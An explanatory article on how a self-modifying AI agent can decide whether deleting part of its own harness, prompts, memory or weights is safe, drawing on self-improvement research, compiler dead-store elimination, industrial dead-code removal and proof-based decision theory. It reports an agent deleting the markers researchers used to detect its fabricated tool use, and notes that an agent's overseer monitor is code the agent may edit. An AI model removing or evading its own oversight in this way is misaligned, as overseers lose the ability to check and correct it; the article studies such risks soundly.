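# How a self-modifying AI agent can decide whether a part of itself is safe to remove

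## What self-modifying agents change, and what "redundant" can mean

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change the code, instructions, tools, decision procedure or weights that produce its later behaviour. Most existing ones are language-model agents. A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results and controls when the run ends. Since a harness is code in ordinary files, an agent that can edit software can usually edit its own harness, if its developers let it.

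Agents that edit themselves tend to add things, and after enough additions some parts look unused. Suppose a coding agent finds a thirty-line block in its own source that restores a file from a saved copy whenever a write is interrupted. The block never ran in the 3,000 tasks the agent has logged, so the agent proposes to delete it. The logs are evidence that no write was interrupted during those tasks, or none that the agent noticed. They contain no information about the first task on which one will be. Nor do they show whether another part of the program depends on the block, such as a routine that overwrites files without checking them because a restore is always available. Whether the deletion is safe depends on facts like these, and an agent's run history contains few of them.

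### The editing loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built one of the two systems that put self-editing into practice. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Their system starts from a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and tools for running shell commands and for viewing and editing files. A fixed outer program keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it, favoring high scorers that have few descendants so far. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature. It then receives the proposal as a programming task to carry out on its own codebase.

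The outer program tests the edited agent on ten coding tasks, then on fifty more if it can still edit code, and on a further 140 if it ranks among the best. It discards any agent that fails to compile or can no longer edit a codebase. Every other agent enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent, as two of the best agent's ancestors did. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks in existing Python repositories, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

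An agent that had deleted its file-restoring block would still compile and edit code, so it would meet the condition for staying in the archive.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) uses a simpler loop. The best agent so far looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, then chooses and implements an improvement. The new version is run on the benchmarks, and the loop repeats. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 and raised the agent's score from 17% to 53% on a fixed sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score was 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With swings that large, modest harm from removing a part would be hard to detect.

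Those results are from 2025, and the models used have since been superseded. By late 2026 there are many such systems, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes their common cycle as diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying those that pass. The systems differ most in how they validate edits. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps an edit only if it passes regression tests, which rerun tasks to catch lost abilities. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) checks little more than that the new version runs. Xu's model solves 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then, still running on the same harness, reads the complete records and edits that harness.

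GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote their own harnesses, starting from 49 lines of Python, and gained about 5 points over five rounds. Their harnesses then matched Claude Code and Codex, which engineers had built for general use with those models. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, edited itself and ended up 9.23 points below its starting version.

How far self-improvement goes is still disputed, though the surveys are fairly restrained in their claims. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes, and sometimes improve how they produce the next ones, but finds no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*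 (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. An agent needs neither ability to decide whether to delete thirty lines of its own harness, so the question is already a practical one.

### What an agent can edit

Ren and colleagues divide an agent into its model and the scaffold around it, and note that scaffold edits are usually faster and easier to reverse than model edits. A finer division helps with removals, because deleting a function and deleting a remembered rule go wrong in different ways.

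Self-modifying agents most often change their harness code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Xu's system all let the agent edit all of it except an outer program that runs the loop. *Hyperagents* (2026) also puts the procedure that generates modifications inside the editable program, so an agent can delete part of the code it will use to judge its next deletion.

Prompts and tools are also editable in all of these systems. They are easy to delete, but the effect depends on how the model responds, which reading the code will not reveal. For example, the code doesn't show how often the model would have used a deleted tool or what it will do instead.

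Stored rules and memory are text that an agent writes for its later versions, such as the notes Xu's agent keeps on which edits worked. This text can remain after the reason for it is gone. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the Hyperagents system. Benchmark tasks with self-signed certificates led the agent to store an instruction to skip the security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and, because none of them removed it, wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

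An agent's decision procedure is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its beliefs. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making this rule editable. Its agent reads its own code from running memory and can rewrite the function that selects its next actions by "adding, replacing, or removing logic components". But that function calls a language model, so rewriting it changes the instructions and control flow around the call, not the model's weights, which determine much of the choice. An agent could instead follow an explicit rule, such as searching for a proof that one action leads to the best outcome, and be able to remove a clause from that rule, but such agents remain theoretical.

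Until recently, the weights would also have gone in the theoretical group, at least for an agent that edits them directly instead of training on new data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers and a Python session with all training functions blocked. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. The smaller models in the same family did badly. One with 9 billion weights ran 18 tests of its edits, then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

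The evidence is thin so far. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and noted that every session restarts from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) lets the edited model write the next edit, but the improved model rarely improved its weights again.

Both methods can work by subtraction. The session that Fan and colleagues set up includes a helper that replaces a weight matrix *W* with

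*W* − α*uu*ᵀ*W*

where *u* is a direction of length one in the model's internal state and α is a fraction. The term *uu*ᵀ*W* is the share of the matrix's output that lies along *u*. With α = 0.3 the edit weakens that share by 30%, and with α = 1 it deletes it. The question about the thirty-line block therefore comes up again inside the model, with a direction in place of a function and no source code to read.

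### Five things that go by the name "redundant"

An agent that calls a part of itself redundant may mean any of five things, and each requires different evidence to justify deleting that part.

| State of the part | Example |
|---|---|
| No path through the program reaches it | A line that follows a return statement |
| It could run, but has not | The block that restores a file after a broken write |
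| It runs without visible effect | A monitor that looks for trouble every thirty seconds and finds none |
| It backs up another part | An editing tool in an agent that can also edit files through the shell |
| It works because others know it is there | A rule to drop any partner that breaks an agreement, which partners read and so never trigger |

Unreachable code is the easiest to justify deleting, because the argument depends on the program's text and not on which tasks happened to come up. But code that is unreachable in one version of a program may be reachable in the next. The agent that Yin and colleagues built writes new code into its own memory while running, so a function that has no caller now may gain one later.

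Run logs show a count of zero both for code that can never run and for code that hasn't been needed yet, so tools that rely on logs tend to treat the two alike. Shah and Kathrotia list HarnessBank, a system that checks whether newly added code executes, and describe this check as a filter against dead code. Such a check would also reject a sound recovery routine if nothing needed recovering during the test.

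Xu's results illustrate how much can depend on the choice of tasks. All four of his models added a step that shortens overly long command output before the model sees it. Xu compared GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness with the 49-line original on five benchmarks not used in the evolution. On four of them the scores were close, with an average difference of 1.58 points and a confidence interval that includes zero. On the fifth, a search task over a large collection of web pages, the evolved harness scored 90 and the original scored 34. Xu did not switch off the shortening step by itself, so the comparison is between whole harnesses. But the original had aborted on 65 of the search tasks because of overlong output, and the evolved version answered 57 of those correctly. An agent that tested the step on only the other four benchmarks would have found little reason to keep it.

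The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a monitor like the one in the table, a second language model called the overseer. By default, the overseer runs every thirty seconds. It reads a summary of the agent's activity and can message the agent or cancel its run if the agent is stuck or has strayed from the task. When a run goes well, the overseer costs money without changing the result. It is also part of the code that the agent may edit.

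Testing one part at a time can be misleading when parts back each other up. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change a file with its editing tool or with a shell command. It could still edit files after losing either one, though perhaps more clumsily without the editing tool. Each part would therefore seem dispensable when tested alone, but an agent that removed both could no longer change a file.

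Unlike an agent's other parts, a rule that others know about can work by leading the agent's partners to behave well. Even a complete record of everything the agent has executed would show no trace of such a rule doing anything, because the better the rule works, the less often the agent has to act on it.

### Why remove anything

Given all this, an agent might simply keep every part it has. The case against doing so starts with money and time, and some systems build it into the score. Robeyns and colleagues choose the next editing agent by a utility that combines benchmark score (from 0 to 1), cost and running time per problem:

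*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

with costs above $10 and times above 300 seconds counted at those limits, and with a further penalty for runs that time out. One percentage point of score is worth 0.005. So is a saving of twenty cents, or of six seconds. A deletion that loses a point of accuracy and saves thirty cents per problem therefore raises the agent's utility, and since the average problem cost about $2 during their run, a saving of that size is not far-fetched. No term in the formula stands for rare accidents.

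Prompts and stored rules add to the agent's work each time the model reads them. Shah and Kathrotia describe how agents that add a rule after each failure end up with growing, contradictory instruction files, which slow the agent and clutter the model's context. To avoid this, one system they list, RRSI, uses a language-model critic to reject task-specific rules and prune dead code.

Removing text does not always save money, though. In two of Xu's three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the evolved harness removed old reasoning and shortened old tool output before every call to the model. This changed the earlier part of each request, so the provider could no longer reuse much of its stored computation, and those runs cost $650 and $624. The third run, which trimmed only when the history grew too long, used about as many input tokens and cost $203.

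Some parts make an agent worse. Robeyns and colleagues tested their agent on two sets of mathematics and science questions. One of its models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on them alone, but the full agent averaged 76%. They suspect that home-made components for step-by-step reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well. If they are right, deleting those components would have improved the agent, and the same will be true of other parts that compensate for weaknesses newer models no longer have.

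A smaller harness is also easier to inspect. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to follow. Xu's four models ended their first five rounds with harnesses of 221 to 1,086 lines. But removal can also defeat inspection, as when one agent in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers that the researchers used to detect fabricated tool use.

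GPT-5.6 Luna declined mainly because it cut too much. In the first round, Luna added a step that deletes older conversation history when the history grows too long, and over the next three rounds it reduced the amount kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The deleted history included information the model still needed and, in tasks with a user, the user's own requests. Runs grew longer as the model repeatedly inspected its surroundings. Luna treated the long runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further. The share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 6% to 31%. The loop never compared a new version's score with the old one's, so it kept every cut.

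## Defining what must stay the same and finding what depends on the part

GPT-5.6 Luna could keep cutting its conversation history because its loop didn't specify what a cut had to preserve. An agent that wants to delete its thirty-line restore block needs to define what must be preserved before it looks at any evidence, because the same evidence can support or rule out the deletion depending on that definition.

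### A definition of safe removal

Call the agent *A*, the component *p*, and the agent without that component *A* − *p*. The specification *S* is an explicit statement of what a change must leave true, and *E* is the set of situations in which it must stay true. Removing *p* is safe relative to *S* and *E* if

for every situation *e* in *E*: if *A* meets *S* in *e*, then *A* − *p* meets *S* in *e*.

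The condition allows the smaller agent to act differently, and to succeed where the larger one failed, as long as it loses nothing that the specification protects. A safe removal does not imply that the agent is good. If an agent already leaks passwords in every situation, removing any part of it still counts as safe with respect to passwords.

Suppose *S* requires every file the agent edits to end up in either its new form or its old one. If *E* contains only the 3,000 logged tasks, and no write was interrupted in any of them, then deleting the restore block is safe. The deletion becomes unsafe if *E* also includes a task in which the power fails halfway through a write and the block restores the file.

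The definition applies to the agent's current version. The first Darwin Gödel Machine agent has two ways to edit files and can safely lose either one, but once one is gone, the other is no longer safe to remove. If an agent removes parts one at a time and checks each removal against its current version, the combined removal is also safe, provided that *S* and *E* stay fixed. The combined removal may be unsafe if the agent instead checks each part separately against the original version and then removes them all.

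A language-model agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a workable definition compares probabilities. In each situation, the chance that *A* − *p* meets *S* may be at most ε lower than the chance that *A* does. But these drops can add up over successive removals. With ε = 0.01, twenty removals could all pass and together lower the agent's chance of meeting *S* by 20 percentage points.

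### What a specification may have to cover

The agent's outputs, meaning the answers it gives and the files it leaves behind, obviously belong in *S*. Asking who else can observe the agent helps identify what else belongs there. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) defines the equivalence of two programs relative to an observer. One function picks out the moments when the observer can see anything, and another gives what the observer sees then. The programs are equivalent for that observer if each can produce every sequence of observations that the other can.

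One of their examples compares two tiny programs. The first sets *x* to 5 and *y* to *x* + 1, and the second sets *x* to 3 and *y* to *x* + 3. Someone who sees only the final *y* can't tell the programs apart, because it is 6 in both. Someone who sees only whether each number is odd or even can't either. Anyone who can read the final *x* can tell them apart, because it is 5 in the first and 3 in the second.

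Users see an agent's outputs, while whoever pays for it also sees the running cost. Outputs and cost don't always change together, as in Xu's runs that trimmed old text before every call. Running time can also reveal information. D'Silva and colleagues describe a function that does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not its input matches a certain value, so that an attacker who times it learns nothing. When a compiler optimizes one branch by doing a repeated calculation once and reusing the result, the answers stay the same, but that branch finishes sooner and the attacker can tell which one ran.

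Secrecy also covers the data an agent leaves behind, such as its logs. If an agent deleted the step that blanks out passwords before it writes its log, it would still score the same on any coding benchmark. The people who supervise an agent are observers too, and some parts exist only for them, like the markers that one agent deleted in the side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The hardest item to think of is what the agent or anyone else can prove about the agent. Some theoretical agents choose actions by searching for proofs. They may contain a step called the chicken clause, which never triggers, but deleting it can still change what they decide.

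### How compilers delete the clearing of a password

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, delete useless code whenever they optimize. They judge what is useless by a language standard far more careful than any specification an agent is likely to have, yet an omission in that standard causes a well-known security problem.

A program may read a password into a block of memory, check it, and then overwrite the block with zeros so that nobody can recover the password. No later instruction reads the zeros, so the overwrite is what compiler writers call a dead store, and a standard optimization deletes it.

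The deletion is correct by the rules of the language. The C standard describes an idealized machine on which a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns, and researchers have proved the optimization sound in several ways. On a real computer the bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them, so an attacker who finds a bug that exposes memory can read the password. D'Silva and colleagues trace the problem to proofs that model the program's state but not the machine's, which means *S* omitted an observer, the attacker who can read memory.

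Programmers have known about this since at least 2002, when someone filed a bug report against the GCC compiler titled "Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security". In *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017) checked how well security software avoided the problem. They compiled eleven projects, including OpenSSL, OpenSSH, Tor and the Bitcoin client, with a version of the Clang compiler that reported the clearing writes it deleted.

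The developers of all eleven projects were security specialists, and each project already had some method of clearing memory. Four projects used a method that can fail, four had a sound method that developers sometimes forgot to use, and only three used a sound method throughout. Across the eleven projects, Clang deleted 51 writes meant to clear memory, and the researchers judged that 32 of them concerned sensitive data. Eight of the deleted writes were in OpenVPN. All eight concerned sensitive data, and one was meant to erase a session key.

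Yang and colleagues conclude that automatic regression tests cannot catch a program's failure to clear a password, because the program gives the same answers either way. The only reliable check they found was to read the compiled program by hand, and even then the result may not carry over to another platform, compiler or optimization level. One of the clearing methods in Libsodium, a cryptographic library, works under ordinary compilation but fails if the compiler optimizes the whole program at the linking stage. Libsodium avoided losing writes only because its developers did not turn that option on. *E* therefore has to include the configurations an agent may run in as well as the tasks it may receive, since a part that makes no difference with the current language model may matter with the next one.

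Adding secrecy to the specification also makes a removal much harder to check. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that an algorithm can confirm in polynomial time that a removal of dead stores preserves a program's results. Whether the removal introduces a new leak is undecidable in general. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so in practice no known method is practical for all large cases. Their own algorithm is fast and never approves a removal that adds a leak, but it rejects some harmless ones.

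Removing dead stores had little effect on performance. Yang and colleagues changed Clang to keep any dead store that looks like deliberate clearing, which they defined as writing a constant over a fixed number of bytes in a variable about to go out of use. Performance on SPEC 2006, a standard set of speed tests, stayed within 1% of normal. Turning off dead store removal altogether changed performance by at most 2% on one program and 1% on the others. An agent could likewise keep every part that looks like a safeguard, without working out whether each one matters.

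Programmers now have better ways to state the missing requirement. The 2023 revision of the C standard added memset_explicit, which clears memory with writes that compilers are not supposed to delete. The GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, added the function in version 2.43 (Huettel, 2026, *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available*). The library's implementation, in *memset_explicit.c*, writes the bytes in the usual way and then issues an empty instruction that the compiler must treat as possibly reading them.

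Clearing one variable may leave copies of its value elsewhere. GCC 14 therefore added an attribute that zeroes a function's whole working area in memory when the function returns. An option in GCC 11 clears the processor registers that a function used. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that the Linux kernel adopted this option in version 5.15.

Adoption is slow, and the wording is still in dispute. In April 2026, gniibe filed the switch to memset_explicit in Libgcrypt, one of the eleven projects, as a wishlist item. According to the standard, the function is meant to make sensitive information "inaccessible". In LLVM's *Implement `memset_explicit`*, a discussion among compiler developers, one participant objected that this has no definite meaning and that the only usable requirement, that the write always take place, is in a footnote.

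Compilers also delete safeguards because *E* is too small. D'Silva and colleagues give the example of a function that multiplies two numbers to find how much memory it needs, then exits if the result has overflowed. The C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, which allows a compiler to assume that overflow never happens. The compiler therefore deletes the check as unnecessary, and the program loses its protection against the overflow the programmer had foreseen. Yang and colleagues mention STACK, a tool that looks for code at risk of this kind of deletion and uncovered 160 new bugs in widely used systems.

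*Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, describes compiler developers and users who disagree about who is at fault. The developers expect users to know every assumption in the language, while the users assume that their code is secure as written. A self-modifying agent can have the same misunderstanding with its earlier versions if the version that wrote a check didn't record what the check was for.

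### Searching for dependents

With *S* and *E* written down, the agent can look for whatever relies on the part. The usual starting point is a call graph, which has a node for each function and an arrow from each function to the ones it calls. The agent follows the arrows from every place where the program can begin and marks each function it reaches. Unmarked functions are candidates for deletion. The agent can also follow the arrows backwards from a single function to find its callers, their callers and so on.

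One part of the agent can depend on another without calling it. For example, a routine that skips its checks because a restore is always available depends on the restore block, even if it never calls that block, so a call graph would not show the dependency.

A call graph also misses calls to names that the program puts together while running. Consider this line in a Python harness:

`handler = getattr(tools, "restore_" + kind)`

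If `kind` is "file", the line fetches the function `restore_file`, but the function's name doesn't appear in the line. A graph built from the source text therefore has no arrow from the line to the function, and a text search for `restore_file` won't find the line. A usage log, which records the functions that ran, will show the connection only if `kind` was "file" at some point during the logged period.

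Agent harnesses can also hide dependencies in prompts. Often the only code that can call a tool is a general-purpose line that runs whatever tool the language model selects, and the model selects it because a sentence in the prompt suggests it. The call graph doesn't show this dependency because the prompt is only a string in the code. Searching the prompts for the tool's name finds only sentences that use that name, so it would miss an instruction such as "try the recovery tool if a file looks damaged". An agent therefore has to read its prompts and stored rules for references to the part, and even then it can't be sure how the model will interpret them.

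Usage logs have a plainer weakness, which is that they are short. Suppose the agent uses a part once a year, on a random date. The chance that a 90-day log includes that date is

90 / 365 ≈ 0.25

so three times out of four the log shows no use at all. If an agent had ten such parts and deleted everything with a count of zero, it would delete seven or eight of them on average. Longer logs help slowly. If the need arises at random and only averages once a year, the log must cover about three years to have a 95% chance of recording it even once.

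### Why no method finds every dead line

Better tools can narrow these gaps, but no tool can close them for every program. Suppose someone had a method, CanRun, that takes any program and any line in it and always answers correctly whether that line can ever run. Now take any program *Q* and any input *x*, and write a new program with two lines:

1. Run *Q* on *x*.
2. Print "finished".

Line 2 runs if *Q* eventually stops on *x* and never runs otherwise. CanRun's answer for line 2 would therefore settle whether *Q* stops on *x*, for any *Q* and *x*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method solves this halting problem for all programs, so CanRun cannot exist. If such a method existed, somebody could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite.

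The result rules out only a method that is right about every line of every program. Many methods sometimes answer "unknown" but are right whenever they give a definite answer. Such a method can establish, without solving the halting problem, that a line straight after a return statement can't run. The question is also decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite, but even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far too many to check.

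When the analysis can't determine whether a line of code is live, a careful tool treats it as live. In an agent's harness, this often marks unused code as live, which is a safe error because it doesn't lead the agent to remove something it needs. The analysis can't predict what text a language model will return, so it must assume that the model could name any available tool and count every tool as reachable. The agent then has to rely on its logs instead.

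### Automatic deletion at Google and Meta

Google and Meta both run systems that combine these signals. Google's is called Sensenmann (Norman, 2023). Google's build system records which programs use which libraries, so libraries that no program uses are easy to find. Unused programs are harder to identify because people can run a program directly, even if no other code refers to it. Google therefore logs each run of its internal programs. If one program is in active use and another last ran over a year ago, Sensenmann marks the first program and all its libraries as alive. It proposes deleting the second, along with any libraries that only the second used.

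Tests complicate this scheme because Google's testing system runs a library's tests whether or not anything else uses the library. If test runs counted as use, no tested library would ever look dead. Sensenmann therefore ties each library to its test and keeps or deletes the two together. When it is unclear which test belongs to which library, it guesses by comparing their names. Norman gives two cases that look identical in the graph. In one, a test compresses data and then decompresses it, so it tests both libraries. In the other, a test uses a URL encoder only to help test a web server.

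In self-modifying systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the logs come from benchmark runs, which are tests. Under Google's rule, such an agent would have almost no evidence that it uses any of its parts.

Sensenmann submits over 1,000 deletions a week for engineers to review, and by 2023 it had deleted nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Engineers can put exceptions on a blocklist, such as code that exists only to show how to use a library, or programs that run where Google gets no logs.

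Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, the Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework, which combines a dependency graph from Meta's compilers with records of actual use. In one example, a table links web addresses, including "/photos/", to the code that handles them. Any request to that address would run the photo code, so the source code alone can't show whether it ever runs. If Meta's logs show no such requests, Meta can remove both the table entry and the code.

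SCARF also ignores some references. For example, a line that checks whether an object is a PhotoRenderer is not a reason to keep the PhotoRenderer code if nothing in the program ever creates one. An earlier version looked for individual functions and variables that nothing referred to. SCARF now examines the whole graph, so it can also find groups of functions that refer only to each other. This change increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

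As a fallback, SCARF searches the code for the candidate's name as plain text, in case another program refers to it through a string. This leaves some dead code in place, which Meta accepts because it regards wrong deletions as the more serious error. SCARF also deletes unused data tables, according to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), and these are at risk too because a program in another language may refer to one by name. When Meta removes a whole product, staff following the playbooks in its *Automating product deprecation* (2023) notify users and disable the product before anyone deletes the code, which gives some protection.

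In five years, SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code through over 370,000 change requests. Engineers review the requests, and the mistakes they catch typically reveal a kind of use missing from the graph. For some languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge deletions without human review. Wrong deletions sometimes reach production, where Meta relies on other safeguards to catch them.

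Norman and Meta both describe in-house systems, and neither gives an error rate. Independent evidence is scarce. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), the research paper on SCARF, reports finding little earlier work on removing dead code at industrial scale. Graphs, logs and text search together seem able to find a great deal of dead code, but it is unknown how often an agent would be wrong if it acted on them without a reviewer. Despite Meta's automation, *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) still found major manual initiatives there to delete accumulated dead code.

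A developer's blog post, *I Used an AI Agent to Delete 5,000 Lines of Dead Code*, describes the same problem on a small scale. The project used Spring, a Java framework that finds classes by their labels at startup and connects them, so a class can be essential even if no other code mentions it. The developer gave the agent a list of these labels and told it never to flag a class that had one. The agent searched only for kinds of code whose references are all visible in the source. This is one person's account, but the precaution would be easy to copy. A harness could keep a similar list of every tool that a prompt mentions, every function that the program loads by name, and anything that runs only after a failure.

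### Old code that runs again

An agent that keeps a part because it is in doubt also takes a risk, since something may call unused code as long as it remains callable. Many companies put new features behind flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off, and the code often stays after the flag has served its purpose. Uber's *Introducing Piranha*, which presents a tool for deleting such code, warns that a fault in the flag system could make it executable again.

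Something similar happened at Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the facts in an October 2013 order. Knight's order router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller orders to the market, and it used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

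In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. When trading opened, the flag started Power Peg on that server, and Power Peg kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. In one attempt to stop the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

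If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to start. That is an argument for deletion, but the accident happened during a deletion that reached only seven of the eight copies. The 2005 change also mattered, because programmers stop testing a function once they think of it as dead, and later changes can then break it while it remains callable. An agent that keeps a rarely used part therefore has to keep testing it. An agent that deletes the part has to find every copy, and every flag, prompt and stored rule that could still call for it.

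## A reasoning step that never runs and still changes the decision

Power Peg did damage because it could still run, but deleting the chicken clause can do harm even though the clause never triggers. Nobody could build the proof-searching agents described here, but their behavior follows from a few definitions, so we can work out exactly what the deletion does.

### Agents that decide by proof

The agent is a program that can read its own source code and the code of a second program, the universe. The universe runs the agent and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the result is. The agent reasons in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), which is for proving facts about whole numbers but can also express facts about programs encoded as numbers.

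For each action *a*, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take action *a*, I get utility *u*". It then takes the action with the highest *u*:

```
def agent():
    for a in actions:
        for u in order[a]:
            if provable("if agent() = a, then utility = u"):
                value[a] = u
                break
    return the action with the highest value
```

The list `order[a]` contains the utilities to try for action *a*. If two actions tie, the agent takes the one listed last. The function `provable` is a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether PA proves a statement. No computer can implement one, for the same reason that CanRun cannot exist.

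*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) used an agent of this kind to make updateless decision theory precise. Wei Dai proposed that theory in 2009 for situations where the outcome depends on what an agent's algorithm decides, not only on what its action physically causes. Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. The universe runs the agent's code once to predict its choice and puts $1,000,000 in a box if the agent will take only that box. It then runs the code again to get the actual choice.

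In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) has the agent prove things about its own program because he wants to understand agents that can deduce that another program is a copy of themselves. Such an agent has to reason about its own code. He accepts that in his simple universes the agent would also get correct answers by asking what would happen if some other program always took action *a*.

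### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose the agent can take either 5 or 10, and the universe gives it exactly the amount it takes. PA proves that taking 5 gives 5 and that taking 10 gives 10. The agent should take 10, but it might not.

The problem arises because, in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10, it also proves both "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" and "if the agent takes 10, it gets a million". A statement like this, which is true only because the agent doesn't take the action, is called a spurious counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs an account of counterfactuals with logically impossible premises, and they discuss proof search as one attempt to provide it.

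Say that the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. The agent tries 5 first when it evaluates taking 5, and it tries 0 first when it evaluates taking 10. Benson-Tilsen's derivation then goes as follows, and PA proves every line:

1. If the agent takes 5, it gets 5.
2. The agent's search finds a proof of line 1 and records a value of 5 for taking 5. **(needs the search order)**
3. If PA proves that the agent takes 5, then PA proves that it doesn't take 10.
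4. If PA proves that the agent takes 5, then PA proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".
5. If PA proves that the agent takes 5, then the search finds that statement and records a value of 0 for taking 10. **(needs the search order)**
6. If PA proves that the agent takes 5, then the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
7. The agent takes 5.

The last step uses Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. Line 6 has this form, with "the agent takes 5" as P, so line 7 follows. If PA is sound, meaning everything it proves is true, the agent actually takes 5.

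No line contains an error. Even the statement that taking 10 would give 0 is true in the logical sense, because the agent never chooses to take 10. For the same reason, no later experience will contradict it.

Lines 2 and 5 need the search order because they go from the existence of a proof to the claim that the agent will act on it. PA also proves that taking 10 gives 10, so line 5 holds only because the agent tries 0 before 10 and PA can prove this from the agent's code. If these steps were always available, the same argument with the actions swapped would prove that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent. With this order, the swapped argument fails because it would have to show that the agent records 10 for taking 10, and PA can't rule out that the search stops at 0. Ruling that out would require PA to prove that some statement has no proof, which amounts to proving its own consistency,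 and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot do that.

Benson-Tilsen's general result covers any such order, so it can be used to count how often the problem occurs. With three possible utilities, there are nine combinations of first guesses for the two actions. The agent takes 5 in two of them, when its first guess for taking 10 is 0 and its first guess for taking 5 is either 5 or 10. It takes 10 in the other seven.

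An agent can get a bad search order by accident. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem of spurious proofs. In Slepnev's example, a separate program supplies the agent with a proof. The agent checks that the proof is valid and shows one action to be best, then takes that action. The program searches for a proof that taking 5 is best. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes 5, which makes the claim true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

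Suppose the universe does a long calculation before it pays out 10. The genuine proof has to follow that calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it and so may be much shorter. A designer who tried to save time by making the agent look first at actions with shorter proofs could end up with an agent that takes 5.

### The chicken clause

Vladimir Nesov found a repair in April 2011, and Slepnev published a version of it with the halting oracle later that year. The agent runs these lines before its main search:

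```
    for a in actions:
        if provable("agent() does not return a"):
            return a
```

If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it at once, making the proved statement false. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

If PA is sound, the `return` line never runs. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take 10, the clause would make the agent take 10, so PA would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post showed that consistency is enough for the first action the clause checks. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take that action, it would also prove, from the agent's code, that the clause makes the agent take it, which is a contradiction. The argument for later actions needs a stronger assumption.

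The clause still blocks the derivation above. Suppose the clause checks taking 10 first. If PA proved that the agent takes 5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take 10, and the clause would make the agent take 10. Line 6 therefore becomes "if PA proves that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 10". This no longer has the form Löb's theorem requires, so line 7 doesn't follow.

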